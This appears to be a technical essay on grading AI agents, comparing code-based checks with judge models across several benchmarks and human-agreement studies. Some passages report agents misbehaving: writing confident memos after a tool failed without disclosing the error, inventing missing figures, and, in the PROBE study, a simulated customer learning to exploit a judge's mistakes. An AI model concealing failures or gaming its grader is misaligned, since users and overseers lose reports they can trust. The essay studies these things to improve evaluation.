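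The script always produces the same summary from the same session, but the judge can't recover anything the script leaves out. Counts and file types often don't show whether an edit added a feature or changed an existing one, and the small models recognized only two or three of the 18 sessions that added features. Weng and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from a frontier model that had read the same summaries, so their results don't show how often both models were wrong because the summary lacked the necessary detail.

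A summary can make a model's answers much more accurate when the record is too long for the model to read in full. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested models on questions about 12 long agent sessions. The models answered 85% to 87% of the questions correctly from a summary compiled by code. The stronger model answered only 48% correctly from the last part of the raw log. The summary helped most with questions about the whole session, such as which files the agent had touched.

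However, the questions were about fields that the summary displays by name. Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that code could answer nearly all the questions correctly without a model. An evaluator should use code for any question that a field already answers and a model for the rest.

Limiting what the judge reads can also keep out the agent's own claims. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), the judge receives a structured package of evidence without the agent's reasoning or the full conversation, so an agent that confidently announces success is less likely to persuade it.

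### Rules for a state parser

When a model has to extract the state, the format of its output determines how much code can check afterwards. For a refund run in which the payment system failed to respond, the parser might return this:

```json
{
  "eligibility_result":  {"value": "eligible", "step": 2,
                          "quote": "status: eligible"},
  "refund_amount_cents": {"value": "unknown",  "step": 3,
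                          "quote": "request timed out"},
  "amount_told_cents":   {"value": 10200,      "step": 4,
                          "quote": "$102 is on its way"}
}
```

The evaluator should fix the schema (the names, types, units and permitted values of the variables) before the parser reads any runs. If the parser chose its own names, one run might contain "refund_total" and another "amount_returned", and the evaluator would need a model again to match them. Each variable should record a fact rather than a verdict. To fill in a field called "refund_correct", the model would have to subtract the fee itself, and the record would not show the calculation. If the field is "refund_amount_cents", code can compare it with 10200.

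The schema also needs separate values for "none" and "unknown". "None" means that the record is complete and the agent issued no refund. "Unknown" means that the record doesn't show whether the agent issued one, as after a timeout, when the money may or may not have moved. PayPal's rule that a write counts only if the tool reported success would treat a timeout as no refund, which could be wrong. The checker should instead report the item as undecided, so that a person can look up the payment. If the darktable checker had returned "unknown" when its query failed, it would not have counted the failure against the agent.

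Each value should come with a supporting quote and the step where it appears. Code can then confirm that the quoted words appear at that step and that an amount of 10200 cents matches the "$102" in the quote. This catches invented values but not every misreading. If the agent wrote "you would get $102 if the item were unopened", the quote would be genuine, but the agent would not have confirmed the refund. The parser should also flag any part of the record that it didn't read. An early version of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's summary labelled a list as complete after the software had dropped some of its entries.

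The parser should not receive the expected values, because a model that knows the refund should be $102 may read that figure into an ambiguous sentence. In PayPal's design, only the judge receives the expected final state.

The best way to test a parser is on runs where code can also read the true state. The evaluator can compare the parser's output with that state variable by variable and report accuracy separately for changed and unchanged values, because a parser that always copies the starting state would do well on the unchanged ones.

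The original trajectories are also worth keeping so that a better parser can process them later. Weng and colleagues had two frontier models relabel 500 old sessions. On the 376 where the models agreed, their label matched the stored one only 26.9% of the time.

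## Combining the facts by rule, and what stays with the judge model

Once the state variables have values, a model or a piece of code has to turn them into a verdict. Models often draw the wrong conclusion even when they have the right facts.

### Right facts, wrong conclusion

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examines language models that play poker by a numerical rule. Before each decision, the model states its inputs, such as its chance of winning the hand, and repeats the rule. In 33.4% of its errors, Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, stated plausible inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that did not follow from them. In one case it had the numbers right but called its cards "a weak hand" and based its decision on that impression. The share was 8.4% for another model.

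*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tests models that choose an agent's next action from an ordered list of rules. One model, OpenAI Decisions, made 250 errors. In 149 of these it applied a rule whose condition was false, and in at least 131 of those it had correctly answered questions about all four facts the rules depended on. Another model, Jev, never made this mistake, but in 125 of its 251 errors it skipped a rule that should have come first. Collecting the facts in one short summary restored accuracy to the level the models reached when they saw only the facts. A filled table of variables is therefore useful even if a model makes the final decision.

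Models can also misread exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (2026) describes a case in which a model found the relevant fact but read the exception backwards, and so reached the opposite legal result. *RuleTrek* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on rules from areas such as tax and cybersecurity. Even with the correct rules supplied, the best average score for applying them was 60.43%.

Most rubric rules are simpler than tax law, but *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a benefit from code even for rules with three to five conditions. A model extracted the facts, and then either a fixed rule or the model made the final classification. The model did worse than the rule on two of three tasks. On those tasks, the extra model step seems to have added errors, even though a model looking at all the facts together might have noticed and repaired a bad extraction. A fixed rule can't make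 such repairs, so it can still give a wrong verdict when the extracted facts are wrong.

### The refund, line by line

Suppose that code and a parser have filled in these variables for one refund run:

| Variable | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Price of order 1001, in cents | 12000 | Database before the run |
| New refunds for order 1001 | 1 | Database after the run |
| Refund amount, in cents | 10200 | Database after the run |
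| Order status | returned | Database after the run |
| Other changes | 0 | State diff |
| Eligibility result | eligible | Log |
| Step of the eligibility check | 4 | Log |
| Step of the refund | 3 | Log |
| Amount told to the customer, in cents | 10200 | A model reading the agent's message |

The expected refund is again $102, or 10200 cents. The checker evaluates each condition:

| Condition | With the values filled in | Result |
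|---|---|---|
| One new refund, of the right amount | 1 = 1 and 10200 = 10200 | True |
| The order is marked as returned | returned = returned | True |
| Nothing else changed | 0 = 0 | True |
| The order was eligible, and the check came first | eligible = eligible and 4 < 3 | False |
| The customer heard the right amount | 10200 = 10200 | True |

The run fails because one condition is false. A judge model could easily pass the run, since the order turned out to be eligible and the customer got the right amount.

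The checker also needs a rule for "unknown" values. A sensible rule is to fail the run if any condition is false, pass it if all are true, and otherwise call it undecided. If the parser could not tell what amount the agent told this customer, the run would still fail because the agent did not check eligibility first, and nobody would have to look up the amount. If the agent had checked eligibility first, the unknown amount would leave the run undecided.

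### From a request to a proof

FormalJudge, built by Zhou and colleagues, also separates the facts from the rule, but it writes the rule in a language designed for mathematical proof. In one of its tests, an agent had to read a PDF about media ethics and summarize three dilemmas in a policy memo. The PDF reader returned an error, but the agent wrote a detailed memo anyway, without mentioning the error.

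1. The system splits the question "Was the agent honest?" into small yes-or-no questions. There are 15 for this kind of test, including whether a tool had an error, whether the agent produced a substantive answer, and whether it disclosed any problem.
2. As in the Paris example, a model answers only what code cannot parse. It gets one question at a time and sees only the relevant part of the record. For the question about disclosure, it sees the task and the agent's final answer but not the tool's error message, which the user never saw.
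3. The answers go into a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that can prove statements about a program. Here the facts are error = true, substantive = true and disclosed = false. The rule is that a run is deceptive if error ∧ substantive ∧ ¬disclosed, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
4. Dafny passes the program to Z3, a solver that works out whether logical formulas can be true. True ∧ true ∧ ¬false is true, so the run is deceptive.

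Four more rules cover other kinds of deception, and a run counts as deceptive if any of the five applies. One of them applies only when five facts are all true. It flagged an agent that opened a file on consumer prices, found no figures for the countries it had been asked about, and invented some.

A plain judge model and one that reasoned step by step both wrongly classified the media-ethics run as honest, but a judge that had seen labelled examples classified it correctly.

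### How much FormalJudge gained

Zhou and colleagues compared graders on seven agents' runs in three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, VitaBench whether they respect users' constraints when ordering food or booking travel, and Deceivers whether they admit that a tool has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge throughout. The first column of figures covers GPT-4o's runs on Agent-SafetyBench, and the others are averages over all seven agents, calculated from the published results.

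| Grader | GPT-4o, Agent-SafetyBench | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench | Deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 58.0% | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge with a structured record | 62.3% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
| Judge that writes Python checks | 68.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 77.3% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge had the highest accuracy for every agent on every benchmark. The paper reports an average improvement over judge models of 16.6%. The 21 individual gains over the plain judge range from about 5 to 31 percentage points and average 17.7.

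Accuracy here means agreement with labels produced by models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each graded every run three times, and the majority decided the reference label. It is odd for a paper that calls judge models fundamentally unreliable to treat their majority as the truth, and Claude Opus 4.5 also served as the judge. The appendices give a different source for the VitaBench labels, naming Claude Opus 4.5 alone, with extended reasoning.

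The plain judge's score of 58.0% is suspiciously low, since the same model supplied a third of the panel's votes. The panel may have had better instructions or seen more of each run. On Deceivers, the baseline judges could read at most 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). FormalJudge had the same limit per question but could choose a different excerpt each time.

The Deceivers result has a further problem. According to an appendix, the labels follow from the test's design. The researchers broke the tools, and a run counted as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. FormalJudge's first rule is almost exactly this definition. The plain judge was only asked whether the agent was honest or deceptive, so part of FormalJudge's 28-point lead probably comes from having the definition. The same doubt applies to the paper's most striking result, that a 7-billion-parameter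 judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. That result does suggest that small models can answer narrow questions well once someone knows which questions to ask.

### Whether the proof matters

Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary code cannot replace formal proof, because a Python script checks one execution and may contain undetected bugs, whereas a proof can cover all possible inputs.

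The first point is true, but grading only concerns one execution. By the time FormalJudge applies its rule, the facts of the run are constants. This line of Python gives the same answer as the Dafny version:

```python
deceptive = tool_had_error and substantive and not disclosed
```

Both return true with the values from the media-ethics run, and they would agree on any other values too. The settings for the Deceivers tests list Python as Dafny's target language, for speed.

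A proof is useful when a statement must hold for inputs that nobody has tried. A shop might want to prove that its refund tool never pays out more than the price, for any price and any fee from 0% to 100%. A solver can prove this for every price, but test cases can only cover some of them. A grader that already knows the price and the refund has only one case to check, so it doesn't need a proof.

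A model also writes FormalJudge's rules, so they can contain bugs. Z3 can prove what a rule implies but not whether the rule matches what the user meant, so a rule that misstates the user's intent is equally wrong in Dafny and Python.

FormalJudge beat the Python checks by 11.3 points on average. The more likely reason is how the two graders obtained their facts. The Python judge wrote a single script from the whole log without asking a model separate questions, and a script is a poor tool for deciding whether a memo admits a problem. An appendix describes a baseline in which a judge first extracts the facts and then decides from them without a proof. This would have helped separate the effect of extracting facts from the effect of the proof, but the main results omit it. On VitaBench, the system also included an "aggregator" model, so code may not have made the final decision there.

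Dafny may have a different advantage, which is that it gives agents better feedback. When Zhou and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 the rules it had broken and let it try again, its accuracy on Agent-SafetyBench rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds, and Dafny worked better than Python or plain language. This is useful for improving an agent, but it is weak evidence about which language grades more accurately, because an agent that has read the rule it failed can easily see how to pass next time.

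### When the rule differs from the request

No solver would report the translation error in the paper's Paris example, where the rule accepts hotel bookings that start too late. With *f*₁ for "there is a flight", *f*₄ for the arrival date and *f*₅ for the check-in date, the request is *f*₁ ⇒ *f*₅ = *f*₄. The paper's rule is *f*₁ ⇒ *f*₅ ≥ *f*₄. For a flight that lands on 16 March, the two compare as follows:

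| Hotel check-in | What the user asked for | The paper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Fail | Fail |
| 16 March | Pass | Pass |
| 17 March | Fail | Pass |

The agent in the example booked from 15 March, a date on which the two agree, so the verdict was correct and the error stayed hidden. A traveller with a booking from 17 March would have nowhere to sleep on the first night.

The paper gives two versions of a second rule. In a case study about sharing a file of customer data with an outside agency, the agent must both warn the user beforehand and ask for confirmation. In the later summary of formulas, asking for confirmation is enough. An agent that asks "Shall I send it?" without mentioning the personal data would fail the first version and pass the second. The summary may be a simplification, but a checker would apply whichever version someone gave it.

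*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar rule engine and states that the engine guarantees only correct execution of the rules. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) gives some idea of how often translations are wrong. The researchers inspected 50 reasoning steps that had passed checks by Z3 and judged 46 of the translations faithful. The mistakes included reading "or" as "one or the other but not both" and adding a condition the original did not contain.

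A solver can help here if there are two translations to compare. For example, Z3 could check whether the two Paris rules can ever disagree and return a counterexample, such as arrival on 16 March and check-in on 17 March. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses Z3 in this way to compare a language model's translation of a sentence with formulas that fixed rules derive from a separate analysis of the sentence's meaning. A solver is well suited to this task, unlike evaluating constants, but it can't detect a mistake that both translations share.

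### Items that need a reader

A model or a person has to read the agent's message to judge whether it explained the restocking fee clearly, because no rule over database values can decide a semantic item like this. Evaluators can still limit what they give the model to grade. The Gaia2 verifier compares identifiers exactly and sends only free text to a judge. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses formal checks where it can, Python for conditions such as whether a web link works, and a judge model only for conditions that exist solely in words.

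The judgements left to the model can still be unreliable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even when advanced models judged fine-grained items about research and coding tasks. Taking a majority vote consistently helped, but each extra vote helped less.

An evaluator who has a rule verdict and a judge's score for the same run can report them separately. For the refund agent, they might report that 85% of runs passed every rule and that the average clarity score was 0.6. Nobody then has to decide how much clarity makes up for a wrong payment, and changing the judge model affects only the clarity score.

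Benchmarks often want a single number, however. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, test phone agents on 192 tasks, many of which depend on a user's habits and tastes. In one, a student is short of money and asks the agent to request some from his mother. The judge model scores the message's style, which should be casual and full of emoji, from 0 to 1. For tasks that need both kinds of grading, the score is

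*S* = λ × *S*_rule + (1 − λ) × *S*_judge

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 1 for tasks that code can grade completely and 0 for purely semantic ones. In between, the judge gets more weight when more of the requirements depend on the user's preferences.

Suppose λ is 0.7 for the student's message. If the message goes to his mother but the tone is only half right, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If the tone is perfect but the message goes to his landlord, the score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which seems too high. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses the term compensation for the way easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one under a weighted sum. An evaluator can prevent this by grouping criteria that must all hold, or by giving the run zero whenever a critical rule fails.

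KnowU-Bench also reports a success rate, counting a task as a success only if its score is above 0.99. With λ at 0.7 and every rule satisfied, the judge's score must be above (0.99 − 0.7) / 0.3, or about 0.967, for the task to succeed. A message that the judge rates 0.95 gets a total of 0.985 and fails. The judge's score therefore has 30% of the weight in the average score, but a low one can fail a task even when every rule is satisfied. On the harder personalized tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar average scores, 0.80 and 0.75, but success rates of 44.2% and 20.9%.

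To validate the combined score, Chen and colleagues compared it with the average ratings of four experts on 26 runs. It was closer to the experts' ratings than the score from the rules alone, which is unsurprising because the rules can't measure tone. The test did not include the judge model alone.

The choice of weights is a judgement about what matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which one answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, although the rubric permits both sets. If the rubric doesn't specify how to trade off the criteria, a judge model may choose a trade-off without stating it. This can easily happen under what *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, where the judge receives all the criteria and produces a single score. Combining the criteria with a formula at least makes the trade-off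 visible.

The exact weights may matter less than the rubric items. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the verdicts on individual criteria fixed and changed only how they were weighted and grouped. None of the alternatives gave a consistent improvement, and one gain was 0.27 percentage points. But all of them were ways of averaging, so the result doesn't show that a strict requirement can safely be averaged with the other items.

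### What happens when items are left out

The remaining option is to exclude semantic items. Wei and colleagues excluded the 17 generated OpenComputer tasks that code could not fully check, because they wanted a benchmark others could audit and reproduce. They kept those tasks for diagnosis and plan to release them with a judge-model procedure.

Adding 17 tasks would barely change the results. GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. Its rate would fall to 67.2% if it failed all 17 and rise to 68.8% if it completed them all.

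Earlier selection is harder to measure, because tasks that didn't get past it are not among the 17. The system first proposes tasks without looking at which checks are available, to avoid favoring tasks that are easy to check. But it then filters the proposals by whether code can inspect the outcome. When it later looks for gaps in the benchmark's coverage, it gives priority to those where the result can be checked reliably.

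The benchmark therefore favors tasks that can be checked from what software records in its files. For a drawing program, it can test whether the right boxes and labels exist, but it will have few tasks about whether the diagram is readable. An agent that edits files accurately but arranges diagrams badly would score higher than it should. If 20% of real drawing work depended on appearance, and an agent succeeded at 80% of the checkable tasks but only 40% of the visual ones, the benchmark would report 80%, while the agent's true success rate would be 72% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%).

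Items can also drop out by accident, when a call to the judge model fails. *SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) asks coding agents to build complete business applications and grades them with thousands of small tests. Only 402 of the 18,196 checking operations use a judge model, for matters such as whether a page layout is reasonable. If the judge's service fails, the grader removes the item from both the points earned and the points available, so an outage doesn't count against the agent.

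Leaving out the judge's points when its calls fail can still change the score. Suppose a task has 90 points that code awards and 10 that the judge awards. An agent earns 45 of the 90 and would have earned 2 of the 10, for a total of 47%. If the judge calls fail, its score becomes 45/90, or 50%, for the same software. An agent that would have earned 9 of the 10 points drops from 54% to 50%. The effects of random outages would mostly cancel out over many tasks. But if calls fail more often on long or messy code, say because it exceeds the judge's input limit, the agents that write such code won't be graded on the items where they would have done worst.

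Leaving out "unsure" verdicts has a similar effect. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) points out that this inflates the score when a judge answers only "yes" and "unsure". For example, three "yes" verdicts and seven "unsure" verdicts give a score of 3/3, or 100%.

If a test can't run because something it depends on is broken, such as an application that never starts, Ren and colleagues give the agent zero and keep the points in the total. This is fair because the agent caused the problem. When a judge call fails, the points drop out of the total instead. Ren and colleagues record how many points are lost this way, and they publish a second score that uses only the tests decided by code.

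The best remedy for a failed call is to save the evidence and call the judge again later. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can report a range. The agent with 45 points from code and 10 points undecided has a score between 45% and 55%.

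## Comparisons of explicit checks and judge models on the same runs

Wei and colleagues tested whether a judge model or the OpenComputer benchmark's checking code agreed more often with human graders. All three graded the same completed runs of 120 tasks against the same checklists.

| | Code | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as people on the whole task | 113 of 120 (94.2%) | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
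| Same verdict as people on a single item | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The code disagreed with people on 7 tasks, while the judge disagreed with them on 25. If the two graders were equally accurate, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons.

The checking code read each application's state directly. The judge used the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item, then decided the item from screenshots of those steps, and could request more screenshots. In one run, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighboring spreadsheet cells but typed both into one. This mistake looks almost the same on screen as the correct entry, but the saved workbook records the contents of each cell. In another run, the decisive evidence was an error line in a terminal and a file that the agent never produced. A screenshot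 shows the terminal at only one scroll position, so it can miss the error line.

An explicit check can differ from a holistic verdict in three ways: it splits the verdict into items, it reads the actual state, and code makes the decision. Both graders here used the checklist, so splitting can't explain the gap. But the code grader also had better evidence, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the evidence and how much from letting code decide.

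The conditions also favored the code. OpenComputer contains only tasks that code can check, and the checks had already been repaired once. Before the repairs, their agreement with people on this set was 85.2%, only six points above the judge's. Wei and colleagues don't name the judge model, so it's hard to know how a current frontier model would compare. They also don't say whether the people could open the saved files or saw only the recordings. If they saw only the recordings, they may have missed some of the same errors as the judge.

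### From item errors to task errors

In OpenComputer, the code matched people on 97.3% of items and 94% of tasks, while the judge matched them on 92.2% of items and 79% of tasks. The gap grew from 5 points per item to 15 points per task. Tasks have 6.9 checks on average. If errors were independent and any wrong item made the task verdict wrong, the code would match people on 83% of tasks (0.973^6.9) and the judge on 57% (0.922^6.9), both much lower than the observed figures.

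There were fewer wrong task verdicts than item errors partly because item errors cluster in the same tasks. In the darktable task, one outdated database query made the checker wrong about four items, but those errors could make only one task verdict wrong. At 6.9 checks per task, the 120 tasks would have about 830 items, so the code made roughly 22 item errors and the judge roughly 65. The code got only 7 task verdicts wrong, and the judge 25.

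The other reason is that grading errors on individual items may not change the result of a run that has already failed. Suppose a task has seven items, all of which must pass, and the agent misses one. The grader gets the task wrong only if it overlooks that failure and raises no false alarm on the other six. For the judge, the chance of this is 0.078 × 0.922⁶, or about 5%. But if a run meets all seven items, a single false alarm fails it.

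| Seven-item run | Code gives the right verdict | Judge gives the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met every item | 83% | 57% |
| The agent missed one item | 98% | 95% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and equally common on met and unmet items. Under that assumption, the judge would reach its observed 79% if about four in ten runs met every item and the rest missed one. The same mix would give the code 91%, three points below what Wei and colleagues observed. The gap is consistent with some clustering in the code's errors, but it amounts to only about three tasks. The paper doesn't report how many of the 120 runs human graders passed, so we can't weigh the two explanations more precisely.

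Item errors therefore lower the scores of good agents most. On seven-item tasks, a judge with these error rates would give 57% to an agent that did everything right and about 5% to an agent that always missed one item, which is close to its correct score of zero.

### The same questions for code and a model

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues came closer to a like-for-like test in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026). Their benchmark, VAmoS Energy, has 100 simulated phone calls to a utility company. In each, a voice agent handles two to four requests, such as explaining a bill or setting up a payment plan. The agent must verify the caller before opening the account and get consent before making some changes.

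Before the main test, the researchers graded 97 completed calls in several ways. In one, a judge model received assertions in ordinary prose. In another, it received explicit checks that specified the value to look for, the tolerance, the relevant part of the call and the topic. For the shop's refund, a prose assertion might be "The agent told the customer the correct refund". An explicit check would look for the agent stating a refund of $102 after the eligibility result came back.

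Code could reach a complete verdict on 88 of the 97 calls. The judge with prose assertions agreed with the code on 76 of the 88, and the judge with explicit checks agreed on 85. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the more precise wording, because they also changed how they presented the evidence, giving the model the same excerpts that the code used. The code's verdicts, which served as the reference, were also sometimes wrong.

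The more informative comparison is between code and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same 744 checks with the same excerpts. Terra agreed with the code on 99.1% of checks and Luna on 98.9%. An appendix breaks the results down by type of check, which can be grouped by the evidence each one needs:

| What the check reads | Checks | Terra disagreed with the code | Luna disagreed with the code |
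|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their results | 248 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls and the order of turns in the conversation | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| What the agent said | 462 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 744 | 7 | 8 |

The researchers reviewed these 15 disagreements and found the model right in seven and the code right in eight. All of the code's errors came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for a quantity or a number of payments for a number of months, so all seven should be among the ten disagreements about speech. That leaves the models wrong on three checks of speech and on all five disputed checks of tool calls. In one case, a model missed that the agent had disabled something and then re-enabled it.

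Code was thus more accurate than the models on logged actions, but less accurate on speech. Fifteen disagreements are too few to measure either advantage, and some may be the same check counted once for each model. Still, the pattern supports using code to check logged actions and a model to judge language.

The 99% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because agents in the main test obeyed the rule to verify callers first on 99.0% of calls. A grader that always answered "pass" would have done very well on that check. Meyer and colleagues don't report kappa or the number of passes for each check. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they would have missed any check that both graders got wrong. They revised the assertions again before the main test, and all of them work for Veris AI, which built the simulation platform and the benchmark.

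### Judge models that decide one item at a time

A narrow question doesn't guarantee a good answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a model to pose as an airline customer and lead a booking agent into breaking its rules. Code checked 16 of the agent's 20 rules during training, and a judge model helped decide the other four:

- The agent mentions premium options when they are available.
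- It suggests a round trip when a return seems likely.
- It gets explicit confirmation before it makes, changes or cancels a booking.
- It never reveals internal pricing codes.

The judge received one rule at a time, with the relevant part of the conversation and the evidence from the tools. It was prompted to answer "violation" or "no violation" and give a one-sentence reason.

Two people then labelled 208 of these decisions, taken from 85 runs, and disagreed on only one. The judge's answers on the other 207 were as follows:

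| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a violation | 38 | 121 |
| Judge found none | 4 | 44 |

The judge flagged 77% of the cases and the people flagged 20%. They agreed on 39.6% of the cases, and the kappa of 0.084 is barely better than chance. A grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with the people on 80%.

The judge did worst on the confirmation rule, where people rejected every violation it reported. That rule applies only if the agent tries to change something, which it rarely did. In the final tests, the agent made hundreds of searches but at most nine bookings or holds per set of 50 conversations. The judge apparently didn't apply this condition and flagged conversations with nothing to confirm. Code can't easily make that mistake, because it checks the log for a booking call before it checks for the confirmation. One of the simulated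 customers learned to exploit the error. During its training, the number of violations of this rule that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, and code confirmed none of them.

The judge gave the same label more than 90% of the time on 50 conversations, and this consistency was the researchers' only evidence that it worked until the human study. They don't name the judge model, so readers can't tell whether the result came from a weak model or a strong one. Both annotators are also authors of the paper. Mishra and colleagues don't report a similar comparison between people and the code that later replaced the judge, so the study shows that this judge was bad but not how good the code was.

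Other judges have done far better on single items. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduces RuVerBench, which has 1,615 items about research reports and 843 about the work of coding agents. The judge receives one item with the whole report or run. Two groups of people labelled every item independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808) and then resolved the rest. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on met items and its accuracy on unmet items, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%.

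| Grader | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge model | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Weakest judge model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators were before they settled their disagreements. This comparison slightly favors the annotators, because the final labels came from their own. But the items were cleaner than many that evaluators write, since the researchers had removed ambiguous or unverifiable ones. Even at 89.4% accuracy, if errors were independent and equally common on met and unmet items, a fully correct coding run with seven items would get a wrong verdict more than half the time.

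Many of the judge's errors came from accepting partial evidence or adding requirements that weren't in the item. In one example, an assistant was not allowed to reveal its hidden instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but cited the hidden rule against sharing keys. The judge passed the run because the refusal was correct, even though citing the rule revealed part of the hidden instructions.

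The three strongest judges made mostly different mistakes. On average, 16% of their errors overlapped on research reports and 21% on coding runs. These results are more encouraging for panels of judges than those of Rao and Callison-Burch, whose judges tended to share their most confident errors.

RuVerBench has no checking code to compare with judge models, but it does test whether judging rubric items in separate calls improves accuracy. On a fifth of the data, six models judged several items per call instead of one item per call. On research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, the effect was small and mixed. On coding runs, which average about 49,000 tokens, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by ten points or more. The model, evidence and items were the same in both conditions, so the loss came from judging the items together. The judge still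 answered each item, so this doesn't test a single holistic verdict.

The judge's instructions also had large effects. Telling the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on coding runs by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt tuned on one judge may therefore not suit another.

### Judge models that can see the state

Judges that see what changed in the database still make errors. In the human study for *MM-ToolSandBox*, which tests agents on phone tasks involving images, three experts independently graded 100 runs from five agents. They received the same information as the judge, including each task's criteria and the state diff. A run had to meet five criteria, covering the main task, the details of the request, tool use, side effects and the accuracy of information.

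The experts agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.782, and their majority passed 44 of the 100 runs. Four judge models graded the same runs:

| Judge model | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Bad runs passed | Good runs failed | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 0.709 | 2 of 56 | 12 of 44 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87% | 0.741 | 10 of 56 | 3 of 44 | 51 |
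| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.677 | 9 of 56 | 7 of 44 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.578 | 2 of 56 | 18 of 44 | 28 |

Claude and Qwen agreed with the experts almost equally often, but Claude erred toward failing runs and Qwen toward passing them, so the pass rate was 34% with Claude as the judge and 51% with Qwen. The researchers chose Claude because it rarely passes a bad run. That is sensible if a false pass is harmful, but it understates how often agents succeed.

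On the full benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate also varied with the judge, from 48.8% with Claude to 53.5% with Gemini and 58.5% with Qwen. The ranking of the ten agents barely changed (rank correlations between judges were 0.95 to 0.99). But the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, and other agents only 1.3 points higher.

*MM-ToolSandBox* also scores the final state with code, which gives partial credit for a state that is close to the right one, whereas the judge fails a run for one wrong detail. The judge failed 52% of the GPT-5.4 runs and 48% of the Claude Opus 4.5 runs that the code scored at 0.8 or more out of 1. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Opus under the code, 0.865 to 0.848, but lower under the judge, 41.5% to 48.8%. The paper doesn't compare a strict pass-or-fail version of the code with the experts' verdicts on the same 100 runs, which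 would have tested the two designs directly.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what access to the state adds by having the same two models grade 516 runs on 155 tasks, both with that access and from the record alone. For tasks with files, databases and office software, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools. For web research, the judge could search and open pages.

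The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The table gives the average of three gradings without and then with access:

| Type of task | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad web research | 60.8 → 65.9 | 63.7 → 72.5 |
| Deep web research | 68.4 → 75.7 | 62.9 → 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 → 67.3 | 66.3 → 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 → 76.3 | 58.4 → 83.1 |
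| Text documents | 48.4 → 72.2 | 69.8 → 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 → 81.9 | 70.1 → 79.7 |
| Overall | 59.0 → 72.4 | 64.5 → 77.3 |

Access helped both models on every type of task, by about 13 points overall. It helped most with presentations and least with databases. This is probably because the record of a database task already contains the queries and their results, while a list of mouse clicks doesn't show what the finished slide looks like.

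The scores are less impressive than the improvement. The file and database runs are roughly balanced between successes and failures, so a grader that passed everything would have a precision of about 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67. GPT-5 mini with full access scored 67.3 on databases, which is no better. A stronger model can also make up for missing evidence. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 overall from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with access, although the paper describes its judges with access as consistently better than the best judges without it.

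Access also gave the models more steps to gather evidence and think, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. But more reasoning alone probably does not explain most of the gain, because GPT-5 mini did slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at medium, and DeepSeek gained nothing overall from reasoning.

Shi and colleagues can't use their data to compare these judges with code. Checking scripts produced the first labels for the file, database and office tasks, and people then corrected those labels by hand. Any similar script would have an unfair advantage when scored against them.

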